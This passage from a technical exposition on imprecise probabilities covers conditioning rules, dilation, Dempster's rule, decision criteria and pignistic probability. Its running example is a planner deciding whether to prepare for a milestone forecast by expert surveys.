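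The generalised Bayes rule can still give a wider interval than the experts' forecasts warrant, because the box contains distributions that no expert holds. For 2041–2060, the same two experts' updated probabilities are 0.23 and 0.41, but conditioning their box gives 0.18 to 0.54. An analyst who has the individual curves should update each one and then pool them again. Adamczewski's median curve, with 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, gives 0.75 for 2049–2103 after the update, so the range of 0 to 1 is a poor guide to what a typical respondent would expect.

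Gong and Meng also prove that if every distribution gives an observation a positive probability, updating on it with the generalised Bayes rule can't narrow an interval of 0 to 1. Waiting for more evidence won't make such a forecast informative, so the analyst has to ask the experts again.

### Dilation

In the survey example, learning that the milestone had not arrived by 2048 slightly widened the interval for the probability of arrival in 2049–2103, from 0–0.99 to 0–1. Dilation is a stronger effect in which the interval widens whatever the news is. The survey example is not dilation, because if the milestone had arrived by 2048, that probability would have been exactly 0.

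Dilation does occur with the two milestones that each have an even chance of arriving by 2035 and whose dependence is unknown. Learning that milestone A arrives widens the probability of milestone B from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, because B could be certain to arrive or certain not to. Learning that A doesn't arrive has the same effect.

This can make a cautious planner behave oddly. Suppose a ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if B arrives. Before she learns whether A arrived, the ticket has an expected gain of 0.05, so she would buy it. Afterward, whether or not A arrived, her worst case is an expected loss of 0.45, so she would refuse it. She might pay to avoid the news. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, cites an argument by Teddy Seidenfeld against using the worst-case rule for sequences of decisions.

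The two worst cases for the ticket can't both be true, because if A's arrival would rule out B, then A's failure would guarantee B. Gong and Meng attribute dilation to incompatible assumptions like these, one for each possible piece of news. They consider dilation troubling if the interval is an estimate of an unknown probability, but less so if the interval gives acceptable betting prices, because a wider interval then only means fewer bets.

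Dempster's conditioning can have a worse defect, which is that it can produce a sure loss. In a well-known puzzle, one of three condemned prisoners, chosen at random, will get parole. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. Dempster's rule raises A's chance of parole from 1/3 to 1/2, whichever name he hears. If he treats both numbers as prices for a ticket that pays 1 if he is paroled, he will sell it for slightly more than 1/3 before the guard answers and buy it back for slightly less than 1/2 afterwards, losing money whatever happens. The generalised Bayes rule widens his chance from 1/3 to a range of 0 to 1/2 after either answer. This is dilation, but Gong and Meng prove that the rule never produces a sure loss.

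### Whether to prepare

Suppose the planner has to decide today. Preparing costs 9. If she doesn't prepare and the milestone arrives by 2048, she loses 40. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of arrival by 2048 is above 9/40 = 0.225, but the box allows anything from 0.01 to 0.60. Her expected loss without preparation therefore lies between 0.4 and 24, so the bounds alone don't determine whether she should prepare.

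Under the worst-case rule she compares 24 with 9 and prepares. Under the best-case rule she compares 0.4 with 9 and doesn't. A compromise, which Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, calls the generalised Hurwicz criterion, puts a weight w on the worst case and 1 − w on the best:

24w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 23.6w

This exceeds 9 when w is above about 0.36, so even a mildly optimistic planner would prepare. Denœux mentions that w can be interpreted as the planner's subjective probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. Another proposal is to calculate w from how much mass lies on large sets, which gives 0.59 if the only outcomes are "by 2048" and "later or never". Denœux considers that method weakly justified.

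Other rules remove options that are clearly worse and may leave several. Suppose the planner can also prepare partly, at a cost of 5, which reduces the loss from 40 to 20. If the probability of arrival by 2048 is p, her expected loss is then 5 + 20p. Partial preparation is better than full preparation when p is below 0.2, and better than none when p is above 0.25. Neither alternative is better at every p, so the rule called maximality keeps partial preparation. But partial preparation is not the best of the three options at any p, so a stricter rule called E-admissibility removes it. Both rules keep full preparation and no preparation, so the planner still has to choose.

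The individual curves may help her more than another rule would. The median curve gives 20% by 2048, an expected loss of 8, so at least half of the curves favour not preparing. The average of the curves probably favours preparing, because with quartiles of 1%, 20% and 60% it must lie between 20% and 45%, and only the lowest part of that range is below the 22.5% threshold for preparing.

The planner's decision can also depend on the conditioning rule. Suppose 2048 passes without the milestone and she faces the same costs for arrival from 2049 to 2103. Dempster's conditioning gives arrival in that period a probability of at least 0.24, so she should prepare under any of these decision rules. Conditioning every distribution gives an expected loss of 0 to 40, which leaves open whether she should prepare.

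Athanassoglou, Bosetti and de Maere d'Aertrycke (2012), in *Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions*, studied a real decision about how much to invest in solar research. They used survey data on how experts expected funding to affect the technology, and treated the choice of how to pool the experts' opinions as uncertain. They found that more aggressive investment was likely to bring significant benefits, especially after allowing for that uncertainty, so ambiguity is not always a reason to spend less.

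### Splitting each mass equally

Smets uses belief functions to represent what people believe, but ordinary probabilities to decide what they should do. To get the probability of an outcome x, he splits each mass equally among the outcomes in its set:

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / |A|, over all sets A that contain x

*Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (2013) derives the pignistic probability from coherence requirements on bets, which lead to a generalised principle of insufficient reason.

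With three periods, the probability of arrival by 2048 is 0.01 + 0.24/2 + 0.35/3 = 0.247. The expected loss without preparation is 9.9, so the planner prepares. If she splits the last period into "after 2103" and "never", the 0.35 on the whole frame is divided among four outcomes instead of three. The split adds no evidence about arrival by 2048, but it lowers that probability to 0.01 + 0.24/2 + 0.35/4 = 0.218 and the expected loss to 8.7, so she no longer prepares.

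| How the planner cuts the timeline | Probability by 2048 | Expected loss if unprepared | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2048; later or never | 0.305 | 12.2 | Prepare |
| Three periods | 0.247 | 9.9 | Prepare |
| Three periods, the last split in two | 0.218 | 8.7 | Do not prepare |
| Single years 2027–2103; later or never | 0.177 | 7.1 | Do not prepare |

Denœux reports a proof by Nic Wilson that, over all ways of subdividing the outcomes, the pignistic expectation ranges from the lower to the upper expectation. The planner can therefore bring the probability as close as she likes to 0.01 or 0.60 by dividing the timeline finely enough in the right places. The partition acts as an unstated parameter of the rule. Using three periods is equivalent to putting a weight of 0.40 on the worst case. Splitting the last period lowers that weight to 0.35, which changes the planner's choice because the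 threshold is 0.36.

Smets answered that the planner must choose a "betting frame" before calculating anything. Denœux objects that it isn't always clear how to choose one. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (2013) gives a case where the obvious frame is wrong.

The planner would naturally distinguish only the outcomes that affect her costs, as in the first row of the table. This gives the midpoint of 0.01 and 0.60, or a weight of 1/2 on the worst case. It works for one decision, but if she does the same for each period separately, she gets 0.305 for arrival by 2048, 0.495 for 2049–2103, and 0.375 for later or never, which add up to 1.175. She would then pay 1.175 for three tickets, one for each period, of which exactly one pays 1.

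### One probability or an interval

Smets's main argument for reducing a belief function to one probability is that it protects people from sure loss when they have to bet. He also argued that the conversion should be linear, meaning that averaging two mass functions and then converting gives the same answer as converting each and then averaging. Only the equal split has this property. Denœux says that people did not generally find linearity compelling when Smets proposed it as an axiom, and that Smets's later derivation of it from expected utility needs critical re-examination.

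A more practical argument is that many decisions must end in a single choice. In *The intersection probability*, Cuzzolin (2022) adds that the worst-case and best-case rules each use only part of the information. His method needs only a lower and an upper probability for each outcome. It starts every outcome at its lower bound and moves them all the same fraction of the way to their upper bounds, until the probabilities sum to one. For the survey masses, the probability of arrival by 2048 is 0.26 with three periods and 0.20 after splitting the last one, so the planner's decision again depends on the partition.

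Current practice also favours a single number. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, collected about 370 candidate publications and found that probabilistic methods still predominate. Organisations in many fields have made only limited operational use of the alternatives.

*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) argues against reduction because the pignistic rule has no parameter for a person's attitude to ambiguity and can rank a worse option above a better one. For example, suppose one plan pays 0, 10 or 10 if the milestone comes early, in the middle or late, and another pays 0, 8 or 9. The first plan is never worse. But if all the mass is on the whole frame and the analyst splits it equally over each plan's distinct payoffs, the first plan is worth (0 + 10)/2 = 5 and the second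 (0 + 8 + 9)/3 = 5.67. Splitting the mass over the periods avoids this mistake because the analyst then uses the same probabilities for both plans.

Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed an axiom that rules out the equal split by making the value of a set of outcomes depend only on the worst and best of them. Together with the usual axioms of expected utility, it leads to a weighted mix of the worst and best cases, although the weight may vary with the outcomes. This seems the better rule for a milestone forecast. The planner still has to choose a weight, but others can see and dispute it, whereas few readers would notice that the decision under the equal split depended on listing "never" separately.

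### Which operations need a belief function

Most of these methods still work when the pooled table has negative weights. The table of methods lists the weakest class of bounds for which each one works in general.

| Operation | Weakest class |
|---|---|
| Conditioning every distribution | Coherent |
| Worst-case, best-case and mixed rules | Coherent |
| Maximality and E-admissibility | Coherent |
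| Closed formula for the generalised Bayes rule | 2-monotone |
| Dempster's conditioning | 2-monotone |
| Dempster's rule for combining sources | Belief function |
| Splitting masses equally, read as dividing evidence | Belief function |

Gong and Meng show that Dempster's conditioning keeps 2-monotone bounds 2-monotone, so a few negative weights need not prevent its use. The closed formula can fail for bounds that are only coherent. Suppose the planner learns only that the milestone arrived sometime in 2031–2060. In the four-period example, both experts had given equal probabilities to 2031–2040 and 2041–2060, so each now gives 0.5 to 2031–2040. Applying the closed formula to their envelope gives 0.3 to 0.7 for the same period. The analyst should instead update each expert's distribution or solve the minimisation directly.
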